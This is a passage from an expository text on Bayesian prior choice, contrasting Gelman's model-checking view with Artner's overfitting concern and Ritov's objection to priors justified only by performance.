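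Gelman and colleagues see little use in distinguishing subjective from objective priors, and prefer to ask what information a prior contains. They don't think a prior has to be a pure statement of belief. Because all models are approximations, and which of a prior's errors matter depends on the data and the question, they think it reasonable to choose the prior in light of the rest of the model. The analyst then tests the whole model, first by simulating from the prior and later by checking whether the fitted model can reproduce the data and predict new cases.

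This approach would not automatically justify the prior under which no predictors are likely to matter, because Gelman and colleagues want a prior both to generate plausible data and to lead to good predictions. They acknowledge that these aims can conflict. Their example is the half-Cauchy prior, which sometimes generates absurd standard deviations, although other statisticians have made a good case for its performance.

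Revising a model after seeing how it fits can also lead to overfitting. In *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference* (2024), Richard Artner reminds Gelman of his admission that this can happen when Bayesians use the same data to improve a model and to predict with it. Artner says he has not seen research on how much damage this does when analysts repeatedly replace their priors and models with better ones. Checking the model against outside knowledge or testing its predictions on held-out data avoids the problem.

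The two sides disagree less about priors such as R2-D2 or a prior on the number of whales, where experts know more about the outcome than about the parameters, as they do with the length of an evolutionary tree. They disagree more when the only justification for a prior is that its estimates perform well. Ritov says that a posterior without a believable prior is "creatio ex nihilo", creation out of nothing, and that calling its output a probability adds little. He makes an exception when all reasonable priors lead to practically the same posterior. The two programs for the 1,000 sites do not meet that condition, since their results still differ enormously after a year with 50 failures.
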